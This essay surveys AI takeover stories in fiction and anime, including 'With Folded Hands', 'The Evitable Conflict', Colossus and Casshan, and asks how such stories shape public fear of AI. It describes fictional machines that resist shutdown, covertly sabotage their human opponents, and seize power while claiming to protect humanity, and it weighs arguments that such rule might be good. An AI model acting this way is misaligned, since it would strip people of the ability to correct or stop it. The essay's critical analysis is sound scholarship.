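# AI takeover in film and anime and its influence on what the public thinks about AI risk

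## What takeover stories are and how they could change what people think

In an AI takeover, one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power over human affairs that people cannot take back. None has happened, but writers and film-makers have imagined one for well over a century, from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose citizens ban machinery for fear of what it may become, to Hollywood blockbusters and Japanese animation, or anime. Scientists have worried about it too. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, predicted that machines would at some stage take control, and he referred to *Erewhon* to explain what he meant.

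In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 per cent of American adults feared AI could threaten civilisation, and a Politico poll of September 2026 put the share at 63 per cent. What happens in a story, what people borrow from it when they talk, and what it leads them to believe are separate things, but people often confuse them when they blame or credit films for such fears. Someone can know that Skynet is the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and use the name in conversation, without thinking such a network is likely.

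### Takeover, rebellion and loss of control

A machine rebellion is a story in which machines built to serve people turn against them, for whatever reason. Loss of control is a situation, in fiction or in life, in which people can no longer correct, stop or steer an AI system whose actions matter to them. Either can happen without a takeover. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew, but its rebellion fails when the last astronaut disconnects it. In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on and worships a vast automatic system, and is helpless when it breaks down, though nobody rebels.

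Researchers use "loss of control" more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It calls the loss active when a system undermines the people overseeing it, for instance by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown, and passive when people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that their own control weakens. Forster's story is about passive loss of control, while film-makers mostly prefer the active kind, which gives them an antagonist.

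*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares published definitions of AI loss of control, some based on control and others on human oversight, and concludes that they differ too much to yield a common one. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this literature never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry even after a great harvest, so command over crops, or over machines, is only part of what people want from control. Under this definition, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would keep them from reliably achieving their goals.

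### Why the machines turn

Takeover stories differ in the reason they give for the machines' behaviour. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), manufactured workers revolt against their exploitation and kill most of humanity, losing in the process the secret of how to make more of themselves. The play introduced the word "robot" for these workers, from a Slavonic word for forced labour. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, traces the same pattern of rebellion through to the *Terminator* films and the television series *Westworld*.

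Other machines act in self-defence, as Skynet does when its operators try to switch it off. HAL has conflicting orders to help the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it behaves more and more erratically as a result. These categories are loose, since HAL starts killing once it learns that the astronauts may disconnect it, and a viewer could fairly call that self-defence too.

In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines' motive is domination, and they hold humanity captive inside a simulation of ordinary life. In the children's anime film *Doraemon: Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth*, a robot that people made to invent things for them puts them in jail. The machines of *The Matrix* get a different motive in *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of animated shorts set in the same world. Its account of how the war began shows them starting out as mistreated servants, much like Čapek's robots.

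In other takeover stories, the machines mean to protect people or the planet. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the inventor Tony Stark helps create an artificial intelligence, Ultron, to keep the peace on Earth. Ultron concludes that humanity is the obstacle to peace and tries to exterminate it. The robots in the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974) use gentler methods. They decide to improve a planet's inhabitants by removing whatever stops them from feeling happy, including the drive to reproduce, and the population dies out.

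Control is a theme in all of these plots. An analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, described by the Royal Society, found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring motif in films about AI. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear, where the hope or the fear applies depending on who has control. They pair the fear of an uprising with the hope that AI will give its owners power over others. The protective stories do not fit that pairing well, because people wanted the machine to keep them safe. The Royal Society's account covers the English-speaking West, so its generalisations may not hold for anime.

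### When the machine keeps its purpose

In a protective takeover, the machine restricts or kills people to save humanity, peace or the planet. In most rebellions something has gone wrong with the machine, but a protective takeover can start with a machine that is doing its job. Ultron's makers wanted peace, and Ultron pursues it, but they had assumed that people would survive. Researchers call this a misspecified goal, meaning an instruction that, when followed literally, produces something the people who gave it did not want.

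In takeover stories, the possible remedy depends on the machine's motive. Better treatment might have kept Čapek's robots at work, and consistent orders might have saved HAL's crew. But if a machine takes control to protect people, making it more devoted to that purpose makes matters worse. This motive deserves separate attention because people lose control even though the machine keeps its assigned purpose.

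According to Chin and colleagues, whoever is in control must be able to reset goals as well as set them. By that standard, people can lose control to a machine even when it does what they asked. Suppose a machine ended war for good, as people had once asked, and harmed nobody. They would still have no way to revise the request, trade a little safety for a little freedom, or cancel it.

Having power over people does not always disempower them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent and the coach works for their benefit, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales therefore counts power over people as disempowering only when it is illegitimate, and calls that domination. He distinguishes it from incapacitation,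 in which people lose the capacity to build a good life, and from disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer has a say in where civilisation goes. Unlike the coach, a gentle AI guardian would rule people who had not consented and could not dismiss it. It might leave daily life comfortable enough to avoid incapacitating anyone, while still dominating and disenfranchising everyone.

Bales assumes AI systems with no concern for human flourishing, so the well-meaning guardian is a marginal case for his argument, and he leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable. Audiences may be undecided too, and a viewer who is tired of wars could leave the cinema half persuaded by the machine. Protective stories might thus make people readier to hand over control as well as more afraid of losing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the belief that less human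 control would be a good thing among the real-world reasons why someone might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine that control.

### How a story could change an opinion

The Royal Society has little doubt that stories about AI matter. It says exaggerated fears and expectations can affect public confidence and contribute to a misinformed debate, with consequences for research, funding and regulation. This view draws on the experience of workshop participants, some of whom had been involved in public debates over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. Their experience is a good reason to suspect that stories influence opinion, but it doesn't measure that influence. Measuring it requires knowing what to look for, and fiction could affect opinion in several ways that would each produce different evidence.

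The simplest way takeover stories could change what people think is by teaching them facts, or what they take for facts. Few people have watched engineers train an AI system, so a film may give them the most detailed picture of a thinking machine they have seen. They might come away with the mistaken belief that a dangerous AI needs a robot body, or that a computer turns hostile the moment it becomes self-aware. If this happens, people who have just seen a film in which self-awareness brings hostility should endorse that idea more often than people who saw something else, and the two groups should not differ on topics the film didn't cover.

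A film might also make a scenario easier to recall without adding any new belief. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "availability heuristic" for the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. News of a plane crash, for example, can make flying seem more dangerous for a while, although the odds have hardly changed. Many people have seen a robot uprising on screen, so it comes to mind more readily than most other possible futures.

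Researchers can look for an availability effect with priming, which means bringing an idea to mind just before a question to see whether the answer changes. They remind a random half of the participants of a film, ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is, and compare the answers. Higher estimates in the reminded half would suggest an availability effect, particularly if the gap closed after some days. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the film may have no influence, or it may be so familiar that the other half were already thinking of it.

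According to cultivation theory, long exposure to a kind of media gradually shifts viewers' picture of the world towards the one shown on screen. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out the theory in the 1970s for television as a whole, and later researchers applied it to single genres, including science fiction. One laboratory session cannot test it, so researchers would need to follow the same people for years and check whether the beliefs of heavy viewers of the genre move away from those of light viewers and towards what the genre shows, after accounting for differences such as age and education. The shift need not be towards fear. Science fiction has plenty of friendly robots, and even a frightening film can make its subject appealing. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) had a horror plot about virtual reality but still stirred up enthusiasm for the technology.

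Narrative transportation is the degree to which a reader or viewer is mentally and emotionally absorbed in a story. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how immersed they felt. In this account, absorption matters more than the amount of viewing. A deeply absorbed person is thought to accept claims that they would object to in a newspaper column, because they don't stop to argue with the story. If so, the most absorbed members of an audience should change their minds most. That pattern alone wouldn't show that absorption changes minds, since people who already find a machine uprising plausible may be the ones who get absorbed. An experiment that distracted half of an audience would give stronger evidence if the distracted half changed their minds less.

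Finally, stories can influence conversation by supplying words and images, which need not involve persuasion. A title or a character can become shorthand for a whole scenario that the listener is assumed to know, which is how Turing used *Erewhon*. Such references are easy to find by counting the names of films in newspapers, speeches and interviews, or by looking at which pictures editors choose for articles about AI. They are also easy to over-interpret, since an engineer who assures a reporter that her system is "not Skynet" is using the shorthand to deny the scenario. Counts show which stories people refer to, but showing that those stories also shape their thinking would require evidence that people who mention a particular film go on to reason as if its details applied, for example by worrying about robot soldiers and overlooking software that has no body.

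### Watching films and fearing AI

Much of the available evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they watch and what they fear, then check whether the two are correlated, meaning that they tend to go together. A correlation does not show that the films caused the fear. In an invented survey of 200 people, 100 follow technology news closely, and 80 of them watch takeover films. Only 20 of the other 100 do. In this example, films frighten nobody, but news reports have made half of the news followers afraid of AI, and one in ten of the others is afraid for other reasons. If these rates are the same whether or not people watch the films, 42 of the 100 film watchers are afraid (40 news followers and 2 others), compared with 18 of the 100 people who don't watch them (10 news followers and 8 others). Film watchers are therefore more than twice as likely to be afraid, even though the films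 had no effect.

The influence could equally run the other way, with people who already fear AI seeking out films about it. Statistical adjustment helps account for how closely people follow the news, if the survey asked about that, but it does little to address reversed influence when all the answers were collected at one time. A more reliable method is to assign people at random to watch different films. The groups then differ only by chance beforehand, and any difference afterwards that is larger than chance would produce is the film's effect. However, such an experiment usually covers only one viewing and the hour after it, while the suspected influence comes from decades of takeover films.

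A survey that found viewers and non-viewers equally afraid of AI would not prove that the films had no influence, because many people who have never seen *The Terminator* know about Skynet from headlines and friends.

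## Machines that rule for our own good in Williamson, Asimov and Colossus

Unlike Skynet, which attacks people to save itself, the machines in three older stories take control because their makers told them to keep people safe, and they never abandon that task. Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) and Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, set the pattern for stories of protective takeover, but they differ on how bad such a takeover would be.

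### The humanoids and their directive

In Williamson's story, people have settled many planets, and on one of them a man called Underhill sells clumsy household robots. A rival firm opens a showroom in his town almost overnight. Its sleek black robots, called humanoids, need no human staff because a single computer on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all. They follow one rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The rule doesn't specify what a humanoid should do when the person it is guarding orders it to stop.

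The humanoids win their first customers by being better than the competition. They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for full service. Underhill's salesmen start to quit, his bank calls in his loans, and a court whose judges already have humanoid assistants liquidates his business. He refuses to sign anything, but his wife, Aurora, has accepted the trial. The humanoid in their kitchen still takes orders from her at this stage, and it tells him that it can't leave unless she asks.

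The humanoids then start banning whatever they consider dangerous. People may no longer drive, so every car must have a humanoid driver. Underhill can't work the taps in his new bathroom, in case he drowns himself, or open a window, in case he falls out. Aurora loses her kitchen knives and needles, then her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life, and finally her novels, because they deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. By the time she begs to be rid of the humanoids, her wishes no longer count, and the nearest one assures her that it will serve all men forever. Most of these bans have a reason behind them, since knives do cut people. But the humanoids accept no risk, however small, and weigh nothing else against safety, so they also ban things far less dangerous than knives. No ban stops Underhill's daughter from playing the violin, but the humanoids play so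 well that she sees no point in practising.

The surgery follows from the same reasoning. Underhill's lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor, and he describes what they have done on other worlds. They have banned most active sports, and science too, because laboratories can produce danger. Many people found such a life unbearable, and the humanoids used brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis to make them happy. Sledge had designed the humanoids to ensure happiness as well as safety, so they treat misery as another harm to remove. The treatment also ends resistance. A man who had crossed a radioactive wilderness to shoot Sledge woke from his operation smiling, with no memory of why he had come. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing Williamson's robots with Asimov's, stresses that the operations remove both the impulse to rebel and the memory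 of having rebelled.

Sledge can't correct his mistake because he built the central computer to protect the directive from all human meddling. His discovery had led to weapons that ruined Wing IV, and the war had left him trusting machines more than people. When he tried to rewrite the directive so that people could take risks if they pleased, the humanoids overpowered him and sent him away. He had exempted himself from their control, but they set the exemption aside once he threatened the directive.

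With Underhill's help, Sledge builds a weapon in the rooms over the garage that is meant to destroy Wing IV. The humanoids have known about it all along and let him finish because they want its power source. When the attack fails, Sledge collapses and gives up his exemption, and the humanoids operate on him. The next day he is cheerful and no longer believes that he invented anything. As a humanoid drives Underhill home, he insists in terror that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation. At the end of the story he sits with his hands folded on his knees and has nothing left to do. A Galaxy Press article on the story's background connects the title with a Roman gesture of surrender.

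Williamson's first readers knew from the opening page that the machines' rule was a disaster, because Astounding Science Fiction (1947) printed the story under a line declaring that to serve mankind was good but "to protect" was "to destroy". Sledge agrees, and says he found futility to be worse than war, crime, want and death. A reader could still argue with him, since a war had killed almost everyone on his planet, and its victims might have accepted a life of card games and supervised walks instead. Williamson also concedes, through Underhill, that Sledge really is happy after the operation. The ending is horrible to anyone who thinks happiness is worth little when someone else has installed it, but people who care only about how a life feels from the inside may disagree.

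Williamson gave two accounts of where the story came from. In a remark reproduced in azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch*, he traced it to the mood after the atomic bombing of Japan, when he feared that inventions made with the best intentions might have "disastrous consequences in the long run". In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), he traced it to his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where the adults worked so hard to keep him from danger that he felt trapped by people he loved too much to hate. The second account explains why the humanoids are so polite. Underhill's family can't point to any malice in them, which makes them harder to resist than an enemy would be.

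Williamson softened the outcome in his sequel, the novel *The Humanoids* (1949), which retells the idea with new characters. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* contrasts the "chilling dystopian conclusion" of the original with the more hopeful novel. Its hero, the scientist Clay Forester, fights the humanoids and ends up grateful to them, but only after they and their human allies have altered his mind, so the hopeful ending is open to the same objection as Sledge's recovery. The publisher's blurb for a 1996 edition containing both works, on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Humanoids*, is built around the question of whether the robots are perfect servants or perfect masters.

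### Asimov's reply to Frankenstein

Asimov had set out to write a different kind of robot story. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist makes a living creature that kills the people he loves, and by the 1930s magazine writers had reused the plot many times with robots. Asimov explained in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) that he had grown tired of this plot as a young reader and resented its moral. He argued that knowledge has its dangers, but that people usually respond by adding safeguards, such as handles on knives and banisters on stairs, rather than by giving it up. Since robots are manufactured too, he thought their engineers would build in safeguards as a matter of course.

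His safeguards were the Three Laws. According to Roger Clarke, who has analysed them at length, Asimov formulated them in 1940 with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, who later published "With Folded Hands" as well. They first appeared in print in the story "Runaround" (1942). In Asimov's order of priority, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
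2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Troynovant regards Asimov's Three Laws as the same basic rules as Williamson's directive. The resemblance is closest in the second half of the First Law, which requires a robot to act to prevent harm to humans. Asimov said he added it because of a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, in which a mock commandment forbids killing but doesn't require people to strive "officiously to keep alive". Asimov's robots must intervene, and because this duty overrides obedience, a robot that judged driving too dangerous would have to ignore the driver's protests, as the humanoids do.

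Asimov noticed the difficulty in "Little Lost Robot", also from 1947, in which robots at a research station keep dragging scientists away from radiation that is harmless in small doses. This makes the work impossible, so the managers order some robots built without the clause about inaction. One of these becomes dangerous because it could stand by while somebody died. Asimov's answer to *Frankenstein* therefore works against plots in which nobody thought about safety, but it has less force against Williamson, whose humanoids have a safeguard that never fails.

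### The Machines that run the economy

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's collection *I, Robot*, tests the laws on a whole planet. A Deseret News (2026) article on the story describes its world of 2052, in which giant computers called the Machines have ended famine, waste and unemployment. But a steel company has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output has fallen at the mercury mines in Almadén, Spain. These seem to be small errors, but the Machines aren't supposed to make any. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks them why and learns only that the matter "admits of no explanation".

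Byerley goes through the possible causes one at a time. Experts assure him that the Machines can't be faulty. No one can feed them false figures either, because a Machine rejects any figure that doesn't fit the rest of its data. The remaining possibility is that people are disobeying the Machines. Several of the executives involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who dislike taking instructions from a computer, and Byerley suspects they are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society and bar its members from responsible jobs.

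Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him he has it backwards. Each time an executive disobeys, the Machines use the disobedience as data for their next calculation. Suppose the ideal output of a steelworks is 100 tonnes, and its manager always makes 10 per cent more than he is told to. A Machine that knew this could ask for about 91 tonnes and get 100. If the Machines can correct for disobedience in this way, any error that remains is one they have chosen to leave.

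Calvin concludes that the Machines have left these errors to get rid of their opponents. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity. Economic upheaval would do humanity the most harm, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines, so they must protect themselves first. The law allows them to hurt an individual only slightly, and only for the sake of a greater number. One member of the Society loses his factory but finds another job. A second is no longer in charge of the canal, and the mining company has to sell its Spanish mines. The Machines keep quiet about all this because knowing would make people unhappy, which is also a harm.

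Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful, for two reasons. The first is that the Machines know far more than people do about what would be good for humanity. People might be happier in a farming society with a smaller population, or in a completely urban one, and only the Machines can work out which. The second is that people are giving up nothing they ever had, because humanity was always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces it didn't understand. Calvin says the Machines do understand those forces and will prevent future wars.

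Calvin is more confident in both arguments than she should be. She admits that her whole theory is a guess based on a lifetime with robots, and nobody can check it. If a Machine really had broken down, Byerley would see the same troubled businesses and the same computer that won't explain them. Her second argument treats every lack of control as alike. People can dig wells against a drought, which doesn't adjust itself to defeat them, but the Machines have already allowed for whatever people might try. In Bales's terms the Machines disenfranchise humanity, because people no longer decide where civilisation is going, even though nobody goes hungry.

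Asimov's sympathies were probably closer to Calvin's than to Byerley's. She is the heroine of the collection, and he gives her the last speech. In a thesis on Asimov's robot stories, Googe (2017) finds that even after the Second World War, Asimov still defended technology as a way to help humanity and prevent conflict. But he didn't make Byerley a fool, and he had Calvin list a rigid caste society among the futures toward which the Machines might be leading humanity.

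### The Zeroth Law

Calvin had in effect stated a new law when she spoke of harm to humanity. Asimov named it the Zeroth Law 35 years later in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), in which two robots, Daneel and Giskard, arrive at it by themselves. It forbids a robot to harm humanity, or to let humanity come to harm by failing to act. The full list, which *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* reproduces, places it above the other three laws, so a robot may injure a person or disobey everybody if the good of humanity requires it.

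Daneel and Giskard can hardly bring themselves to discuss such a change. When Daneel begins to wonder aloud whether robots might modify their own laws, he breaks off mid-word, and Giskard warns him to go no further. The new law is even harder to use, because a robot can usually tell whether a person is hurt but has to predict whether humanity will be better off in a thousand years. Giskard discovers a plot to make the Earth radioactive and allows a slow version of it to go ahead, because he believes it will force people to leave and settle the galaxy, which will be good for humanity in the long run. He can't be certain, and the strain of permitting so much harm based on a prediction destroys his brain.

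Daneel survives for thousands of years, and in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) he admits that the Zeroth Law solved the robots' problem only in theory. They could judge an injury to a person, but humanity was an abstraction, and in practice they could never decide what was best for it. This seriously qualifies the earlier story, in which Calvin assumed that a machine with enough data could work out the answer.

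In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, which borrows Asimov's Three Laws, the central computer reasons its way around them and attempts a violent takeover. Asimov's own robots mostly hesitate to go that far. Williamson's robots never hesitate, because they always succeed by their own measure, which counts the dangers they have removed and the people they have made happy.

### Colossus and the peace of the bomb

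Colossus, the computer in Sargent's film, has a narrower task than the humanoids or the Machines. Charles Forbin has designed it to run America's nuclear defences, and his colleagues have sealed it under the Rocky Mountains so that nobody can interfere with it. In theory, a machine that can't panic or be bribed will make retaliation certain, so no enemy will attack. Like Sledge, Forbin has a respectable reason for removing the means of switching his system off, which is to protect it from human weakness.

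TCM's *The Forbin Project* recounts how Colossus, shortly after its launch, detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a connection. The scientists agree, and the two computers are soon exchanging messages in a language of their own. The American and Soviet governments fear for their secrets and cut the link. Colossus demands that they restore it and threatens to retaliate. When the governments hesitate, the computers prepare to launch missiles at each other's countries. The link is restored too late to stop an American missile from destroying a Russian town.

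From then on the computers act together, and they retaliate against every attempt to stop them. Forbin meets his Soviet colleague, Kuprin, to plan how to destroy them, but the computers find out and order Kuprin's execution. Colossus keeps Forbin under constant watch, but he persuades it to allow him private nights with a woman he passes off as his mistress, and he uses her to keep in touch with his team. When the team tries to overload Colossus, it has two of the technicians executed and blows up missile sites in both countries.

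Colossus takes control without changing its purpose. Its builders wanted to prevent war by threatening unbearable punishment, and it does so, but it now directs the threat at them. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes the machine as saying that it was built to prevent war and has succeeded, and that "I will not permit war." In a broadcast to the world, it offers a choice between the peace of plenty and the peace of death. It admits killing thousands but claims it did so to save millions later, and it promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease. It also predicts that people will come to defend its rule out of self-interest, but Forbin replies, "Never!"

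Critics read this ending differently. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* takes the message to be the usual one for such films, that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender to machines. The academic essay *Colossus* calls the ending "bitterly ambiguous" and finds in it a weary defeatism about humanity. It also points out that the scientists largely escape blame, and links the computer's behaviour to the faith in automation that kept the American military going in Vietnam. The two readings are partly compatible, since the film clearly encourages its audience to side with Forbin but gives them little reason to think that his government and its Soviet rival would have kept the peace without Colossus.

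### Disaster or blessing

Williamson's story presents machine rule as a disaster, and Sargent's film does too, though with more doubt about the alternative. Asimov leaves the question open but leans towards calling it a blessing. The amount of freedom people keep can't explain the difference, because people can't change the machines' goals or remove them from power in any of the three. The machines in all three also accept some harm to prevent more. The humanoids may injure a person to spare another a worse injury, the Machines ruin a few careers to protect the economy, and Colossus destroys a town to prevent a war.

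Much of the difference comes from the size of that harm and from who defends it. Calvin and Colossus make nearly the same argument. Calvin tells Byerley that humanity never controlled its own future and that the truth might hurt people's pride, while Colossus tells the world that freedom is an illusion and that pride is all people will lose. Asimov gives the argument to a scientist whom readers have trusted for a whole book, and the people on the losing side find other work. In the film, it comes from a computer that has just killed thousands of people, some of them on screen.

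Williamson's humanoids cause far less bloodshed than Colossus, but his ending is the bleakest of the three because nobody is left who can object. In Asimov's story, Byerley can still be horrified, and in Colossus, Forbin can still shout "Never!" Sledge, who invented the humanoids, thinks after his operation that whoever designed them did a wonderful job.

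## Casshan: a robot built to save the environment turns on humanity

The humanoids, the Machines and Colossus all have the job of keeping people safe, so killing everyone would defeat their purpose. In the Japanese television series *Casshan*, a scientist builds androids, or robots in human form, to repair the environment. They might do that job better with no people around.

Tatsunoko Production, the studio behind *Speed Racer*, made the 35 episodes, which Fuji TV broadcast between October 1973 and June 1974. English-language distributors spell the hero's name either Casshan or Casshern.

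### The android in the castle

Dr. Kotaro Azuma's laboratory is in a castle on a cliff. During a storm, lightning strikes an android called BK-1, which comes to life, drives out the Azuma family and takes over the castle. BK-1 renames himself Braiking Boss and raises a robot army, the Andro Force, which spreads across the world one town at a time.

When the family dog dies, Azuma puts a copy of its brain into a robot dog, Friender, which can turn into a plane or a tank. His teenage son, Tetsuya, sees this and demands the same treatment. He becomes the android Casshan and can never be human again. He can tear robots apart with his bare hands, but he runs on sunlight and sometimes collapses mid-fight. A childhood friend, Luna, travels with him and carries a gun that destroys robots. The mind of Casshan's mother is inside a robot swan that Braiking Boss keeps as a pet, and she slips away at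 night to tell her son what the enemy is planning.

Not everyone wants Casshan's help. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Casshan*, the authorities of one city surrender because they think they can't win. The robots humiliate them, but the writers still treat the pacifist mayor with sympathy. Casshan can't understand people who would accept servitude for the sake of peace. Late in the series, Braiking Boss discovers that Casshan is a machine too and uses the secret to turn the public against him. In the end, Braiking Boss trades his prisoner Azuma for the swan. Azuma promptly uses material from Halley's Comet to make a ray that destroys the Andro Force, and Casshan kills its leader, after which robots work happily for people.

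### Why BK-1 goes to war

Writers on the series agree about the lightning but give BK-1 different motives. In AnimeOshi's database entry, *Neo Human Casshan*, he simply declares that people will now serve him. In The Fandom Post's *Casshan Complete Collection Blu-ray Anime Review* (2014), he wants to meet people, but one encounter goes badly and he decides to wipe them out or enslave them.

The environmental motive appears in Script database's *SHINZOUNINGEN,KYASHĀN 26*, an entry in an online archive of Japanese television scripts. In this version, Azuma invents BK-1 to remove pollution, and lightning makes the robot conscious. BK-1 learns about human society, concludes that people are destroying the environment, and decides to eliminate them. The archive is a more reliable source than a shop or a fan database, but the entry summarises the entire plot beside the script for episode 26, so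 it doesn't establish what BK-1 says in episode 1. SF Encyclopedia's account of the opening doesn't mention pollution. In its version, Azuma has created four androids to help humanity, and lightning activates BK-1 too early. BK-1 then announces that he will conquer the human race.

The androids' environmental job is fairly certain. No Buzzkills' *Neo-Human Casshan* (2019), a fan's blog post about the first episode, describes a catastrophe that harms the forests and oceans, and says Azuma builds the androids in response. TheaterByte's *Casshan* gives BK-1 the humbler task of cleaning up sewage. The writers probably meant BK-1 to go to war because of that job, but none of these accounts quotes him saying so. In any case, a robot could blame people for pollution and still enjoy having them as servants.

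For most of the series, he behaves like an ordinary conqueror. He raids cities for the means to build more robots and sometimes destroys cultural treasures for no practical reason. In the fifth episode, according to Apple TV's *Casshan*, he releases robot rats that eat people's food, and hunger forces the people to become his slaves. A robot that cared only about the environment would not need slaves. TV Tropes' *Neo Human Casshern*, a fan-written guide, adds that between battles he plays golf, tries on human fashions and throws parties for his troops. Children who watched every week would have seen much more of this behavior than of any argument about the environment.

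### A robot for a polluted country

A robot that removes pollution was a topical idea in 1973. The anime critic Ryusuke Hikawa recalls in *Japanese Animation Guide* (2013) that popular films in the 1960s still celebrated factory smoke as a sign of prosperity. But industry had grown much faster than the measures to protect people from it. Martí Escayol, in *El discurso ambiental en Osamu Tezuka* (2011), identifies this mismatch as the background to the environmental themes of Osamu Tezuka, the creator of *Astro Boy*. In 1970 the Japanese parliament passed 14 pollution laws in a single session. In March 1973, about six months before *Casshan* began, a court ordered the chemical company Chisso to compensate people whom its mercury had poisoned at Minamata.

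TheaterByte also finds environmental themes in other series by Tatsuo Yoshida, the studio's founder, so the pollution crisis probably shaped the premise. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because it rests on the dates and the subject rather than on anything Yoshida or his writers said. Animétudes' *The History of Tatsunoko* (2022) explains parts of the series by the animation industry's own crisis between 1969 and 1974.

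### An accident or a conclusion

If the environmental account is right, the war has two causes. Lightning damages BK-1, and he concludes from his task that he should eliminate humanity. In the script archive's version, the lightning gives him the mind he uses to reach that conclusion. But who is to blame, and what precautions are needed, depend on whether the war is traced to the accident or to his reasoning.

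If the lightning corrupted the android, the war is mostly bad luck, and Azuma's mistake was to keep a powerful machine in a cliff-top castle without storm protection or a reliable way to switch it off. Better engineering would have prevented the disaster, and nobody would need to rethink what the androids were for.

If BK-1 reasoned his way from his task to war, a lightning rod would only have delayed the war, because the next android with the same task could reach the same conclusion. Azuma presumably wanted a clean environment for people to live in, but he built a machine that valued the environment and not the people. His mistake was to misspecify the goal. To avoid it, he would have had to make human survival part of the task and keep the power to correct the android in case the task left out something else. The public in the story doesn't see this as a mistake in the goal, and condemns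 Azuma for building a weapon of invasion.

The lightning struck only BK-1, so the other androids' behavior can help test the two explanations. According to SF Encyclopedia, they help him build his army, and according to TheaterByte, the robots all conclude that only destroying humanity can save the environment. If undamaged androids agree with him, the lightning can't be the whole explanation. However, they may not have reached that view independently. According to the distributor's description, reproduced by The Fandom Post, he takes over the other robots and sets them against their makers.

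The ending better fits the explanation that an accident turned Braiking Boss against humanity. Once he and his army are gone, robots cause no more trouble, as if the fault had been his alone. The story never makes anyone answer the charge that people are ruining the planet, though if it was true before the war, it presumably still is.

BK-1's reasoning doesn't require consciousness. A machine would only need a goal that left people out, the ability to work out that they were in the way, and enough power to act on that conclusion. But a child could also learn from the lightning scene that machines turn hostile when they become conscious.

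### How later versions change the motive

In 1993 Tatsunoko began a four-part video series, *Casshan: Robot Hunter*, which begins after the robots have won. According to the distributor's page, Discotek Media's *Casshan*, people built the robots to help avert a complete ecological cataclysm. BK-1 was supposed to lead the restoration. According to TV Tropes' *Casshan*, he defends conquering humanity and nearly wiping it out as the only way to save the planet from human abuse.

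He keeps a mindless robot copy of Azuma, his maker, on a hidden throne and worships it as it repeats Azuma's original instructions in a loop. He killed the real Azuma but trapped a copy of Azuma's mind inside his own, so he could have found out what Azuma meant by those instructions, but he prefers to listen to the recording.

Otaku USA Magazine's article *Casshan* interprets BK-1 as sincerely believing that he is following his creators' directives, but points out that robot armies on several continents must consume huge amounts of metal and oil. An android that wanted to limit damage to the planet would have to count the damage done by his own army. BK-1 executes or flogs anyone who disagrees with him, so nobody can raise this objection. On this reading, the story shows how a machine could keep citing its assigned purpose after it had stopped serving it, which is harder to detect than open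 rebellion.

Azuma's team planned for trouble by making BK-1 the central control unit, so that deactivating him would shut down every other android in the world. Sledge, in Williamson's story, deliberately left people no way to stop his machines. But Azuma's team put the shutdown inside the android most able to defend it, so Casshan has to fight his way to BK-1 to trigger it, and he dies doing it.

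American viewers probably know this version best. The Sci-Fi Channel regularly showed it as a dubbed film in the 1990s, while the 1973 series didn't come out on disc in the United States until 2014.

Kazuaki Kiriya's live-action film *Casshern* (2004) replaces the android with living beings. After a fifty-year war, Azuma tries to grow artificial cells to cure the diseases it left behind, and his research produces a new race of artificial humans, the Neo Sapiens. Soldiers kill most of them, and the survivors try to exterminate humanity, as Theme Ontology's *Casshern story* records. Movie Gazette's *Casshern* (2005) finds only the barest bones of the original plot in the film. The film drops the environmental task and gives the Neo Sapiens a motive closer to that of the workers in *R.U.R.*, who also have a real grievance. The makers could have prevented the attempted extermination only by stopping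 the massacre, because new instructions would not have removed the Neo Sapiens' reason to hate people.

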